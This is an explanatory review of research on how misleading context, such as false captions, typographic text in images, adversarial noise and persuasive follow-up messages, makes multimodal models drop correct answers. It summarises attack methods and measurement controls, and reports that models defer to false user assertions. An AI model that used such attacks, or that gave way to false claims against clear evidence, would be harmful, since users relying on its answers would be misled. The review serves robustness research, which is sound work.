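# How misleading or corrupted context changes the answers of multimodal language models

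## What misleading context is and how its effect is measured

A multimodal language model, or multimodal model for short, is a program that takes images, video or audio as well as text and answers in words. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude work this way, and people use them to read charts, medical scans and street scenes. The model's context is everything it receives before it answers, including the question, pictures, captions, retrieved documents and earlier turns of the conversation. A single piece of wrong information in the context can make the model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have got right.

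*Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs* (Dang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a photograph of a blue bus. A multimodal large language model (MLLM) first identifies the colour correctly. The researchers then ask the same question about the same photograph but add that "blue buses are quite rare in urban areas", and the model answers that the bus is not blue. The added statement is about buses in general, so it can be true even though this bus is blue.

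### How words and pictures become one sequence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Pictures must also be turned into vectors. In LLaVA, an early model with a public design, an image encoder cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches and computes a vector for each. A small trained layer then converts those vectors to the length that the language model requires. The converted vectors go in front of those for the text, and the language model processes the whole sequence in the same way. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the answer, such as "blue" or "B", is chosen using those probabilities.

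Video needs one more step, frame sampling, in which software picks a small number of still frames. The model receives only these frames from the video. *INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for video models, gave every model 16 evenly spaced frames per video, or about one every 19 seconds for a five-minute clip. An event that falls between two frames is missing from the input, so nothing in the frames contradicts a caption that misdescribes it.

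*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), describes the process with three functions. An encoder Eᵢ turns each input Xᵢ into features Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ), a fusion function combines the features as Z = f(Z₁, …, Zₙ), and an output function gives the answer Y = g(Z). In LLaVA, fusion only places the vectors in one row. The model then relies on attention, the operation that computes how much each earlier position in the row contributes to a later one. Flamingo, a DeepMind model from 2022, instead feeds picture features in through separate layers. In both designs, training sets the weights that determine how much a picture counts against a sentence.

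The model receives both captions and questions as text tokens, and nothing in this machinery marks a caption as a claim to check or a question as a request to answer. Chat systems do insert special tokens where a user's turn begins, and the model has information about each token's position, so it can learn to treat sources differently, but it isn't guaranteed to learn this well. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre drew the same conclusion about language models in general in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), which says that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) adds that because picture and text share one context window, the text can affect how the model reads the picture before the model has to resolve any conflict between them.

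The resulting weights can look arbitrary. On questions that mislead models easily, Dang and colleagues put a false hint before the question, and twelve models lost 57% of their right answers on average. When the hint came after the question, they lost 79%. (The paper's text calls the effect of position negligible, but these are its own averages.)

### The ways context goes wrong

False evidence is content that states or shows something untrue about the matter in question, without telling the model what to do. For example, a video of someone opening a door might have a subtitle about closing it. False evidence can be text or visual. In *MC-CXR*, a benchmark of chest X-rays, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) rewrote clinical notes to imply a plausible but wrong finding. They also supplied an earlier X-ray from a different patient and drew arrows that pointed away from the disease.

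Dang and colleagues also use blunter hints of the form "The true answer is B". They call these misleading instructions, but the hints belong here too because they assert something rather than give a command.

A true statement can also mislead. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six language models, using only text. One type of question asks for a state's minimum wage on a given date, such as California's on 1 January 2015. The false context gives a wrong figure for that date, while the out-of-scope context gives the same figure for a date when it was correct, such as 1 January 2016. Of the questions that the models answered correctly without any context, 75.4% switched to the wrong figure with the false context and 29.3% with the out-of-scope context. The note about rare blue buses is similar, since it may well be true in general but does not settle the particular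 case.

Irrelevant material has no bearing on the question. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) compares models' answers when they are given the picture and question alone, when unrelated text follows them, and when an added sentence presents that text as relevant to the picture. The study also records how often models answer "yes", which would reveal a general shift towards agreement unrelated to the text's content.

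A damaged signal contains no false claims but carries less information. Yang and colleagues add noise and motion blur to videos, compress them heavily, and garble subtitles by swapping letters and shifting the timing by half a second to two seconds. They also use adversarial noise, which is hard to classify because it looks like ordinary graininess, but an algorithm has computed it to push the image encoder towards an error.

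Injected instructions are commands, such as one printed in an image, that come from an outside source and are directed at the model. Using them to change a model's behaviour is called prompt injection. They can change the answer without adding anything false about the picture to the context.

Misleading context differs from poisoned training data. In the notation of Jain and colleagues, a model computes Y = F(X; θ), where X is the input and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers set by training. A false caption changes X for one question and leaves θ unchanged. Corrupt examples planted in the training data change θ, so the fault stays in the model whatever the later input. "Context poisoning" means planting false or hostile content in a source that the model will read later, such as a document store, a patient record or the model's own saved memory. Despite the name, this content changes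 X rather than θ, even if it persists for months.

### The paired test

Researchers measure the effect of a piece of context by asking a model the same question in two separate sessions, once without the context and once with it. They keep the picture, the wording and the order of the options the same. Because each question is compared only with itself, differences in difficulty between questions don't distort the result.

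Let R be the number of questions that a model gets right without the misleading context. With the context, S of those R answers are still right and W are wrong, so R = S + W. Of the W wrong answers, T are the trap answer, the particular wrong answer that the context supports. Then:

- flip rate = W / R
- resist rate = S / R = 1 − flip rate
- trap-flip rate = T / R

The consistency rate needs repetition instead of a pair. A researcher runs one identical input m times and counts the runs, k, that give the most common answer:

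- consistency rate = k / m, averaged over the questions

Papers use different names for these quantities. Dang and colleagues call the flip rate the misleading rate, and Lee and colleagues call it the switch-to-wrong rate. Wang and colleagues call the trap-flip rate the lure rate.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with these results:

| Without the context | With the context | Questions |
|---|---|---|
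| Right | Right | 50 |
| Right | Trap answer | 27 |
| Right | Another wrong answer | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

Accuracy is 80% without the context and 60% with it, a fall of 20 points. The flip rate is 30/80, or 37.5%, and the resist rate is 62.5%. The trap-flip rate is 27/80, or 33.75%. The fall in accuracy understates the disturbance because it is a net figure. The model lost 30 right answers and gained 10, so 40 answers changed between right and wrong.

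Misleading context can still produce gains like these ten, because a model that was guessing will sometimes guess right on the second try, and extra text can contain a useful cue by accident. Dang and colleagues report an average wrong-to-right rate of about 83%, but in their experiment each model retried the questions it had first got wrong, this time with a hint naming the correct option. Their figure therefore measures how readily models adopt a true hint and is not comparable with the ten gains.

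Lee and colleagues also report a context-aligned error rate, T / W, which is easy to confuse with the trap-flip rate. It is the share of flips that land on the trap answer, which is 27/30, or 90%, in the worked example. The ratio helps distinguish context that pulls a model toward a particular answer from context that only makes its answers unstable. Across ten models, 74.6% of the flips under misleading text went to the finding that the text implied. Under misleading visual material the share was only 17.6%, though the pictures flipped between 36% and 62% of right answers, depending on the kind of picture. The models chose among twelve labels, so if errors were spread evenly over the eleven wrong ones, about 9% would land on the trap. Most of the flips under misleading pictures were therefore to answers other than the trap.

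All three paired rates share a weakness because their denominator, R, differs from model to model. In *MC-CXR*, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision got 20 of the 240 cases (8.3%) right from the image alone, which is the score expected from guessing at random among twelve labels. With only 20 cases in the denominator, each one changes the flip rate by five points. A flip from a lucky guess is also weak evidence that context can override what a model has read from an image, so it helps to check each model's image-only accuracy before comparing flip rates.

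What counts as a wrong answer also varies. Wang and colleagues offer "insufficient information" as an option and count it separately from the trap answer and the other errors. Lee and colleagues make the model choose one of the labels, so a model that would have declined to answer is scored as either right or wrong.

### What a sound test controls for

When a model changes its answer after being given false context, the falsehood may not be the cause. The added text also makes the input longer and changes its form, and either could change the answer. A truthful version of the same context controls for both. Wang and colleagues take a passage that states the correct answer and replace every mention of that answer with the wrong one, so the two passages differ in nothing else. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* likewise keeps the picture and question fixed and compares no text, true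 text and false text. In its hardest cases, the picture shows something unusual, while the false text supports what is normally the case. The text and the model's parametric knowledge (what it knows from training) then both conflict with the picture, so the condition without text is needed to measure how much the text adds.

The results for Claude Opus 4.7 in *MC-CXR* show why the effect of misleading context should be compared with that of truthful context. The model's accuracy from the image alone was 21.2%. A truthful preliminary note raised it to 66.2% and a misleading one lowered it to 11.7%, so the effect depended on what the note said. Adding an earlier X-ray instead lowered accuracy in both cases, to 16.7% when it came from the wrong patient and to 14.2% when it came from the right one. The drop with the wrong patient's X-ray is therefore not enough to show that the model failed to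 resist misleading evidence, because a second image seems to have disrupted its answers whether or not the image was reliable.

A test also needs people to confirm that the original answer still holds after the misleading material is added. If a false subtitle hides the part of the frame that matters, or leaves a viewer unsure what the question means, a changed answer is not a failure. Yang and colleagues had three annotators, who did not know the official answers, judge samples of the altered videos. With misleading captions, the annotators found 94.0% of the questions still answerable, and on 94.5% of those their majority agreed with the official answer. A model that answered exactly as the human majority did would therefore have a resist rate of about 89% (0.940 × 0.945) on such captions, so no model should be held to 100%. For noise, blur and garbled subtitles, the human figures were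 all 99% or higher.

The official answers need checking too. A radiologist who reviewed the cases for *MC-CXR* overrode the source label in 26 of 240.

Answers can also change between runs on the same input, because most models pick their words partly at random. Dang and colleagues sampled twenty answers per question and found that, among the questions on which models were most easily misled, nearly half had a consistency rate below about 62%. Answering a yes/no question by tossing a fair coin twenty times would give an average rate of 59%. They also found that the rate takes 5 to 15 runs to settle, so measuring it takes a lot of computation, but without some such measurement a flip rate has no baseline. Suppose that in the worked example a second run without misleading context had turned 8 of the 80 right answers wrong. That would be a flip rate of 10%, and the context would account for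 only about 27.5 of the 37.5 percentage points.

Some researchers, including Wang and colleagues, avoid the randomness by always taking the model's most probable answer. A rerun should then give the same result, but a small change to the input may still change the answer. When Dang and colleagues added a single wrong character or word to each question, like a user's typo, their twelve models lost 62% of their right answers on average, with a range from 27% to 91%. A truthful hint cannot reveal this fragility because it supports the right answer. When the hint named the correct option, the models kept about 99% of their right answers. A test of models like these therefore needs a neutral edit as well as a truthful hint. Otherwise, researchers will blame the false hint for changed answers that almost any change to the input would have caused.

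## The view that models trust words over what they see

The simplest explanation for these changed answers is that multimodal models give words more weight than pictures. On this view, a model shown the blue bus recognises the colour correctly but gives more weight to a sentence that casts doubt on it. The idea is plausible because developers usually build these models by attaching an image encoder to a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. If words carry extra weight simply because they are words, tests should show models leaning towards them even when the picture is just as clear and just as likely to be right.

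### Labels that override objects

The evidence begins with CLIP, an image model that OpenAI announced in January 2021. CLIP converts a picture and a list of candidate labels into vectors, then picks the label whose vector is closest to the picture's, rather than writing an answer. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units inside CLIP that respond to an idea in almost any form. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary released with the paper, describes one that responds to a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and CLIP labeled a picture of a poodle as a piggy bank after dollar signs were added to it.

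The researchers then stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on an apple. CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, and Gizmodo reported that it was more confident than before. The team called this a typographic attack and said it needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

In these experiments, the written words that override an object are part of the picture, so CLIP had no separate text that could outweigh the image. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that OpenAI attributed the weakness to training on text and images together. A word printed in a photograph often appears in the caption too, so reading it probably helps match the photograph to its caption.

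Many multimodal models use a CLIP encoder to process images, so they can inherit its tendency to be misled by text in an image. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces this tendency to particular components of the encoder that carry a disproportionate amount of information about written words. Intervening on those components, without retraining, made several multimodal models more accurate on questions about images containing misleading text. Some of the problem therefore arises in the encoder, before the language model receives the image data.

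Cheng et al. (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, measured a performance loss of 42% when they used typographic attacks on multimodal models. Newer models still have this weakness. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, added misleading speech and on-screen words to videos, and the attack success rate against Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 9.5% to 43.4%.

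*SCAM* (2025), a dataset of real-world typographic attacks, shows that multimodal models built on larger language models are less susceptible to these attacks, even though they understand the written text better. This result fits the view badly, because if the language model were simply overriding the image, a larger one should make the multimodal model more susceptible.

### True and false descriptions of the same picture

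Placing text beside the picture tests the view more directly. MAD-Bench (Qian and colleagues, 2024) was an early benchmark of whether multimodal models resist deceptive information in a prompt. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) added a necessary comparison with true text. It used 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For all but the web pages, GPT-4o wrote one true and one false description to go with each image, each sufficient to answer the question without seeing the image. For a question about which green vegetable is on a pizza, the true text mentioned pepper slices and the false text broccoli florets. A third version used an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. Ten models answered each question with each kind of text, with a warning in the prompt that the text might contain errors.

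The researchers also had each model answer from the picture alone and from the text alone. They kept the cases in which these two answers differed, and checked which one the model gave when it had both sources. If pₜ is the share of cases in which it gave the text's answer and pᵢ the share in which it gave the image's, then:

- text preference ratio = pₜ / (pₜ + pᵢ)

These are the results for seven of the models on everyday photographs:

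| Model | Accuracy, picture only | Accuracy with false text | Text preference, true text | Text preference, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 49.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 69.0% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 89.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 13.2% | 29.2% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% | 49.3% | 88.3% | 59.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 79.1% | 67.6% |
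| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 86.3% | 85.5% |

The last two columns contain the best evidence for the view. When true text disagrees with a model's reading of the picture, the reading is usually wrong, so the model should follow the text. If the text is false, the model should usually keep to the picture. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the text about 86% of the time in both situations, so the picture barely helped it tell true text from false. Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text". Seven of the ten models they tested gave the false text's answer more often than their own reading of the photograph.

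Claude Sonnet is a clear exception. It followed true text in half of the conflicts and false text in fewer than a tenth, and the false descriptions did not lower its accuracy. But how often it followed false text depended on the task. The share rose to 29% on mathematical figures, while GPT-4o's rose to 49%. On web pages both shares were below 1%, but the false text there was easier to resist. The researchers inserted an invented brand name into the page's text and, in the example they print, left the real name there as well. The prompt also told the models to treat the screenshot as the primary source.

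In the table, Qwen2-VL-7B has a low ratio even though its accuracy fell by 35 points. The ratio leaves out answers that don't exactly match either source, so it probably understates how much the text affected this model.

Text had much less influence when it was irrelevant to the question. With the unrelated Wikipedia passages, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's ratio on photographs was 4.7%. The models also tended to follow whichever source gave them a more certain answer on its own. They may therefore prefer the source that is easier to answer from, which in this experiment was the text. GPT-4o answered 90% of the photograph questions correctly from the true descriptions alone, against 78% from the pictures alone. Claude Sonnet scored 84% against 67%, and Molmo-7B-D 89% against 76%. A model that couldn't tell which source was false would have some reason to rely more on the text. To isolate a preference for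 words, researchers would need pictures and descriptions that a model can answer from equally well.

### The explanation from training data

Deng and colleagues suggest that the preference arises because models train on far more pure text than text with images. They support this with a theorem about a model that trains on N pure-text examples and M multimodal ones. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its expected errors have these upper bounds:

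- error on pure text: Aₜ + C × M/(N + M) + G
- error on multimodal data: Aₘ + C × N/(N + M) + G

Aₜ and Aₘ are the lowest errors the model could reach on pure text and multimodal data, respectively. C is the largest gap between its errors on the two kinds of data, over all parameter settings the theorem allows. G shrinks as the total amount of data grows. If a model has nine times as much pure text as multimodal data, the first bound includes only a tenth of C, and the second includes nine tenths. The bound for pure text is then tighter, unless Aₜ is much larger than Aₘ.

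The theorem doesn't establish the explanation. An upper bound limits how large an error can be, and the actual error may be far below it. More seriously, the multimodal examples contain both text and pictures, so we can't infer from a high error on them which one a model will follow when they conflict. Deng and colleagues write only that the imbalance may be the cause.

Deng and colleagues' result on model size also fits this account poorly. LLaVA-NeXT's text preference with false text fell from 86% to 68% as the language model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters. Larger language models generally train on at least as much text as small ones, so the share N/(N + M) does not predict this improvement. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text and images, then compare their text preference. Deng and colleagues reduced the preference by fine-tuning on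 1,000 examples, but many of these paired a picture with true, false or irrelevant text and so taught the desired behaviour directly.

### What the 65% figure covers

Dang and colleagues provide the broadest set of flip rates. They added one explicit hint, such as "The true answer is B", to questions from nine standard datasets. Twelve open models, whose weights anyone can download, overturned 65% of their right answers on average. The rate ranged from 46% for GLM4V-9B to 92% for CogVLM. (Figures for single models are less dependable than the average. CogVLM's flip rate on one dataset, SEED-Bench, is 94% in the main results and 25% in a later comparison.)

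The researchers then assembled the Multimodal Uncertainty Benchmark from about 2,500 of the questions, all ones where the explicit hint had misled at least six of the twelve models. They sorted these into a low tier, where the hint had misled six models, a medium tier, where it had misled nine, and a high tier, where it had misled all twelve. They retested the twelve models and added five closed ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. This time they used both explicit hints and implicit ones, which are misleading remarks like the one about rare blue buses.

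The paper's headline averages cover different things:

| Reported average | Models | Questions | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 12 open | Eight standard datasets (64.5% if the ninth, ConBench, is included) | One explicit hint |
| 67% | 12 open, 5 closed | Mean of the three benchmark tiers | One explicit hint |
| 81% | 12 open, 5 closed | Mean of the three benchmark tiers | Implicit remarks, apparently five per question |
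| "above 86%" | 12 open, 5 closed | Matches only the high tier (86.8% explicit, 87.7% implicit) | Both kinds |

The benchmark's explicit rates are high largely because of how the researchers chose the questions. If models behave the same way on a second test, the tier in which the hint misled six of the twelve open models should have a flip rate of roughly 50%, and the other two tiers should have rates of about 75% and 100%. The open models' actual averages were 48%, 71% and 91%. The same questions misled them again, but these rates are weak evidence of how often a hint would mislead them on ordinary questions. The five closed models, which were not used to choose the questions, averaged 40%, 65% and 78%. Questions that mislead one group of models therefore tend to mislead others, but these rates still apply only to questions chosen for being misleading. For ordinary questions, 65% is the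 better estimate.

The 81% average for implicit remarks probably can't be compared fairly with the rate for explicit hints, because it seems to come from using five remarks per question. GPT-4o wrote five implicit remarks for each question, and Dang and colleagues report separate results for using one, three or all five. For nine of the twelve open models, the high-tier rate in the main results is identical to the rate with all five. A single implicit remark flipped 55% of the open models' right answers in the low tier and 66% in the high tier, while a single explicit hint flipped 48% and 91%, so neither kind was consistently stronger. The high-tier comparison also favours explicit hints because the questions were sorted into tiers by their response to those hints.

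Many of these flips may have little to do with the image. Questions that require specialist knowledge, in fields such as chemistry or art, were more susceptible than questions about colour or counting. GPT-4o's misleading remarks were also almost as effective when it wrote them without seeing the image. On the high tier, they flipped 85% of right answers, compared with 88% when it had the image. Dang and colleagues suggest that these questions depend so heavily on specialist knowledge that a text-only attack is enough. If so, the false text is often overriding the model's parametric knowledge, and the image may have contributed little to the original answer.

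### Obeyed or believed

A hint that supplies the answer can change a model's reply without changing how the model interprets the image. Developers train chat models to do what users want, and a user who writes "The true answer is B" may appear to want B. The model may therefore treat the hint as an instruction and follow it. If so, the changed answer doesn't show how the model weighs text against images as evidence.

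Dang and colleagues varied the wording of their hints, which helps a little in separating obedience from deference. Across eleven versions, average flip rates on easier questions ranged from 44% to 61%. The hint "The user's answer is B" was near the bottom at 44%, but it contains no command and doesn't assert that B is correct. Strict obedience therefore can't explain those flips, but deference can, since a model may adopt what a user says against other evidence it has without being told to.

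In another experiment, the researchers put the explicit hint into the image as a watermark instead of the text input, so that it reached the model through the image encoder. The open models' average flip rate rose from 48% to 56% in the low tier and from 71% to 72% in the medium tier. If the models trusted the text input over the image input, the flip rate should have fallen. The result is still compatible with the narrower claim that written words outweigh depicted objects wherever the words appear, which would also cover the apple labelled "iPod".

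Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all eleven of their models answered correctly. They then insisted on a wrong answer in conversation with the models, either by just repeating the false claim or by adding a logical argument, a claim of expertise or an emotional appeal. In one photograph, the highest bird is flying. The repeated claim is that it must be sitting, and the logical argument adds that its wings are folded and there is no motion blur.

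After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%, a flip rate of 48.3%. This is strong evidence that text can make models abandon correct answers to easy questions, although the study had no neutral challenge to show how many answers would have changed anyway. The models also ran without their thinking mode, which lets them reason at length before answering.

The averages conceal opposite patterns. These are the shares of answers that remained correct after one message:

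| Model | Repeated claim | Logical argument | Claimed expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.6% | 45.4% | 58.7% |

All four kinds of message state that the answer should be the false one, so the argued versions contain the bare claim plus reasons for it. GPT-4o resisted three times as often when given reasons, although they should have made the claim at least as persuasive if the model were weighing the text as evidence. Perhaps a remark about folded wings gives the model something to check against the picture, whereas bare insistence conveys only what the user wants to hear. Zhang and colleagues suggest that proprietary models give way to repetition because they are strongly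 trained to follow instructions. That explanation fits GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave way far more often to argument, or GPT-4o mini, which gave way to every kind of message.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B also resisted repetition, but a false argument made them change more than half of their correct answers. This looks more like belief, since they responded to supposed evidence. The same kind of change may therefore have different causes in different models, and an average over all eleven can't distinguish them.

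Zhang and colleagues also measured confidence, as the probability a model assigns to each answer option. Before persuasion, InternVL3-8B gave the false option a probability below 25% on 98.9% of questions. After four rounds, it put 28.7% of the false options in the highest confidence band. The researchers interpret this as the model accepting the falsehood as true. But a model obeying the user would also assign a high probability to the option it was about to give, so this measure doesn't distinguish obedience from belief.

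Obedience is a less likely explanation for Deng and colleagues' results. "The pizza has green broccoli florets" gives no instruction and names no answer option, and the prompt warned that the text could be wrong. Obedience is also a less likely explanation for the effect of Dang and colleagues' implicit remarks, but their test lacks the control. A typo made their models lose about as many right answers as a single implicit remark did.

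A follow-up question would help distinguish the two explanations. After a model has answered "broccoli", a researcher could leave the false description in place and ask the model to list everything visible on the pizza. A model that had followed the description only in its first answer might still list the pepper. If it listed broccoli, the false text would have changed its account of the picture as well as its choice of answer, but the model could still be deferring to the text both times. The test is therefore more informative when the model lists the pepper.

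## The view that models have no stable rule for choosing a source

A rival view is that multimodal models have no fixed preference for text over images. The source a model follows depends on the form of the evidence, its position in the context and what else the context contains, and these influences differ between models. If so, the preference for text that Deng and colleagues measured comes partly from their test setup, and the same models might follow the image if the same facts were arranged differently. The view also predicts that irrelevant text will change answers.

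### One passage in two forms

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models passages that contradict the models' parametric knowledge. Each model received the passage either as ordinary text or as a picture of that text in black on white. Because the content is the same, a model with a stable rule for weighing evidence against its own knowledge should respond the same way to both.

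The researchers asked each model every question five times without a passage, as multiple choice with a "none of the above" option. They treated an answer as the model's belief only if the model gave it all five times, and dropped the other questions. They then picked a passage that supported a different answer, which was false if the model's belief was true and true if the belief was wrong. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model follows contradicting evidence, whether or not it should. Because the filter left each model with its own set of questions, comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons within one. Of the 9,544 questions in ConflictQA, one of the two datasets, 1,198 remained for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 589 for LLaVA-v1.6-34B.

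With the passage in place, each model answered three times. The external-source following rate (EFR) is the share of questions on which all three answers match the passage. The researchers compare the rate for pictures, EFRᵢ, with the rate for text, EFRₜ:

- image-over-text gap = 100 × (EFRᵢ − EFRₜ) / (EFRᵢ + EFRₜ)

The gap is the difference between the rates at which a model followed pictures and text, as a percentage of their sum. It is +100 if the model followed only pictures and −100 if it followed only text. On ConflictQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed about 53.3% of the pictured passages and 21.3% of the text ones, which gives a gap of +42.86. GPT-5.4's rates were roughly 41% and 30%, and its gap was +15.29. The two LLaVA models followed text more often, with gaps of −5.34 and −9.17.

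For the other eight open models, the gap was within five points of zero. Their published figures imply that they followed the contradicting passage more than 80% of the time in either form, which left little room for a difference, so the small gap isn't a sign of good judgement. The preference for pictures is large only in some closed models, and even there it is unreliable. GPT-4o's gap was +9.75 on ConflictQA but −14.74 on NQ-Swap, the second dataset.

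Misreading doesn't explain the differences, because three of the open models transcribed the pictures almost perfectly when Lee, Yoon and Kim asked them to. The closed models' preference is more surprising given other work showing that models usually do worse with pictured text. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports an average accuracy loss of 15.2 points when the pictured text is the only image and 10.5 points when the task includes other images. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that models given text as an image write much shorter answers and skip the step-by-step working. They might also check a passage less carefully against what they know, but Lee, Yoon and Kim asked for answers of one to five words in both conditions, which left little written working to skip.

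Some of the variation comes from the software that prepares the image. Qwen2.5-VL normally resizes a picture as a whole, while LLaVA-v1.6 cuts it into square views. When the researchers prepared Qwen's pictures in LLaVA's way, without changing the model's weights, its gap on NQ-Swap fell from +9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's own −34.92. The reverse swap moved LLaVA only to −30.91, so preparation is one cause among several. The passage's appearance also mattered. Printing all of it in red or on yellow had little effect, but highlighting only the words that contained the answer had a much larger one.

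### When the order decides

In a second experiment the models received a text passage and a pictured passage together. Each model already believed the true answer, and the two passages supported two different false ones. The researchers tried both orders, and let each false passage take its turn as text and as picture. These are the results for seven of the models on ConflictQA:

| Model | Gap, one passage only | Gap, picture then text | Gap, text then picture | Questions on which the favoured source changed with the order |
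|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +42.86 | +79.41 | +84.62 | 4.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | +15.29 | +1.80 | +63.37 | 16.10% |
| Qwen3-Omni | +1.64 | −38.24 | +79.25 | 48.57% |
| OmniVinci | −1.81 | −64.66 | +86.58 | 66.81% |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.27 | −93.03 | +58.77 | 66.55% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −5.34 | −81.64 | −85.65 | 0.89% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −9.17 | −95.45 | −94.86 | 0.00% |

Eight of the 13 models reversed their overall preference on ConflictQA when the order of the passages changed. Seven of them moved towards whichever passage came last, nearest the question. GPT-4o moved the other way, though its published gaps and differences are inconsistent with each other. Six models reversed their preference on NQ-Swap, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B may be a seventh. The main results give its gap with the text last as +33.10, but elsewhere the paper gives the underlying difference in rates as −20.18.

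"No stable rule" describes some of these models poorly. The LLaVA models almost always followed the text in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the picture in both orders on ConflictQA, although its gaps shrank to +4.26 and +19.38 on NQ-Swap. Its large gaps on ConflictQA do not show how seldom it followed either passage, and it was right to ignore them because both were false. The published figures imply that it consistently gave one of the two false answers on about 43% of the ConflictQA questions with the text last and 33% with the picture last.

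The gaps were generally wider on ConflictQA, where a language model wrote each false passage separately. NQ-Swap replaces only the answer in an existing passage, and once the answers are masked, 97.9% of its passage pairs are identical. Lee, Yoon and Kim suggest that form and order affect a model's choice of source more when the two sources have less in common.

### Photographs and false descriptions

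Lee, Yoon and Kim present their findings as contradicting the preference for text that earlier studies reported, but the findings contradict only one version of it, in which models trust the text input over the image input. A picture of a passage still consists of words, so a model can follow the passage and still neglect the pepper in a photograph of a pizza. The results for LLaVA-v1.6-34B even agree with those of Deng and colleagues, who tested the same model under the name LLaVA-NeXT-34B and found that it often followed false text.

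Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same evidence, different judgments*, tested whether order also affects which source a model follows when a description contradicts a photograph. They paired each of 480 photographs with a description that was false about the fact in question, such as the colour of a cup. Every prompt began with an instruction to answer from the image and ended with the question. The photograph and the description came in between, and only their order varied.

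Three small open models chose the right answer 90% to 99% of the time when given only the photographs. Adding a false description after the photograph lowered this to between 24% and 70%, while putting the photograph last raised it to between 36% and 95%. On one set of photographs, Idefics3 fell from 97.5% to 66.9% and recovered to 95.0%, regaining about nine tenths of its loss. On the other set, Pixtral fell from 91.5% to 23.5% and recovered only to 35.6%, regaining less than a fifth. The text therefore pulled answers away from the photograph in both orders, but the size of the effect depended on the order, so a test with one fixed order would misjudge it.

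The order effect also appeared with speech. Putting the photograph or recording last raised the score by 9.8 to 28.1 points in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, six with photographs and six with recordings. Reordering alone doesn't explain this, because swapping the order of a photograph and an unrelated description changed the score by less than three points. When Li and colleagues told the vision models to prioritise the image in any conflict, the order effect was still 89% to 145% of its original size.

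Deng and colleagues had found the opposite in one model, Phi-3.5, which favoured the text more when the image came last. Li and colleagues reproduced that pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose accuracy fell from 42.6% to 28.9% when they moved the image to the end. However, that move swapped the image with a block containing the false description, the task instructions and a warning about unreliable text. In an exploratory test, they kept the instructions and the warning at the start. Moving the image last then raised the share of answers that followed the image by 9.5 points, whereas it had lowered that share by 28.6 points in the original layout. The position of the instructions can therefore determine which order appears to favour the image.

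Many tests cited as evidence of text preference put the picture first and the false text after it, so some of the text's apparent influence must come from its position. Dang and colleagues' results show a similar effect within text, since false hints did more damage after the question than before it.

### A changing preference can still follow a rule

A model's preference for one source over another can vary without being arbitrary. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B images with conflicting text and blurred the images in three steps. Under the heaviest blur, the model's accuracy from the image alone fell from 85.4% to 65.1%. When it had both sources, the share of answers that followed the image fell much further, from 47.3% to 3.2%, and the share that followed the text rose from 42.2% to 84.7%.

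A simple rule could produce this abrupt switch. If a model follows whichever source gives it the more certain answer, as Deng and colleagues' models tended to, a modest loss of image clarity can change its choice in many close cases at once. Images are also often harder for models to use than text. In *TokenSwap* (2026), replacing one concept in a written question with an image lowered models' accuracy by 13.5 points, and replacing more lowered it by about 20. A model that followed certainty would therefore appear to prefer text in most tests.

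Certainty can't be the whole rule, because Li and colleagues changed models' answers without altering either source. A fuller rule would combine certainty with position and form. Researchers could test for such a rule by measuring how certain a model is when given each source alone, fitting the rule to the model's choices on half of the conflicts, and predicting its choices on the rest. If the predictions held for new datasets and layouts, the model would have a stable rule, though one more complicated than a preference for words. If they failed whenever the dataset changed, that would support the stronger claim that the model has no stable rule. The gaps in the table can't settle this because they are averages over questions and don't show the model's certainty about each one.

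### Text with no bearing on the question

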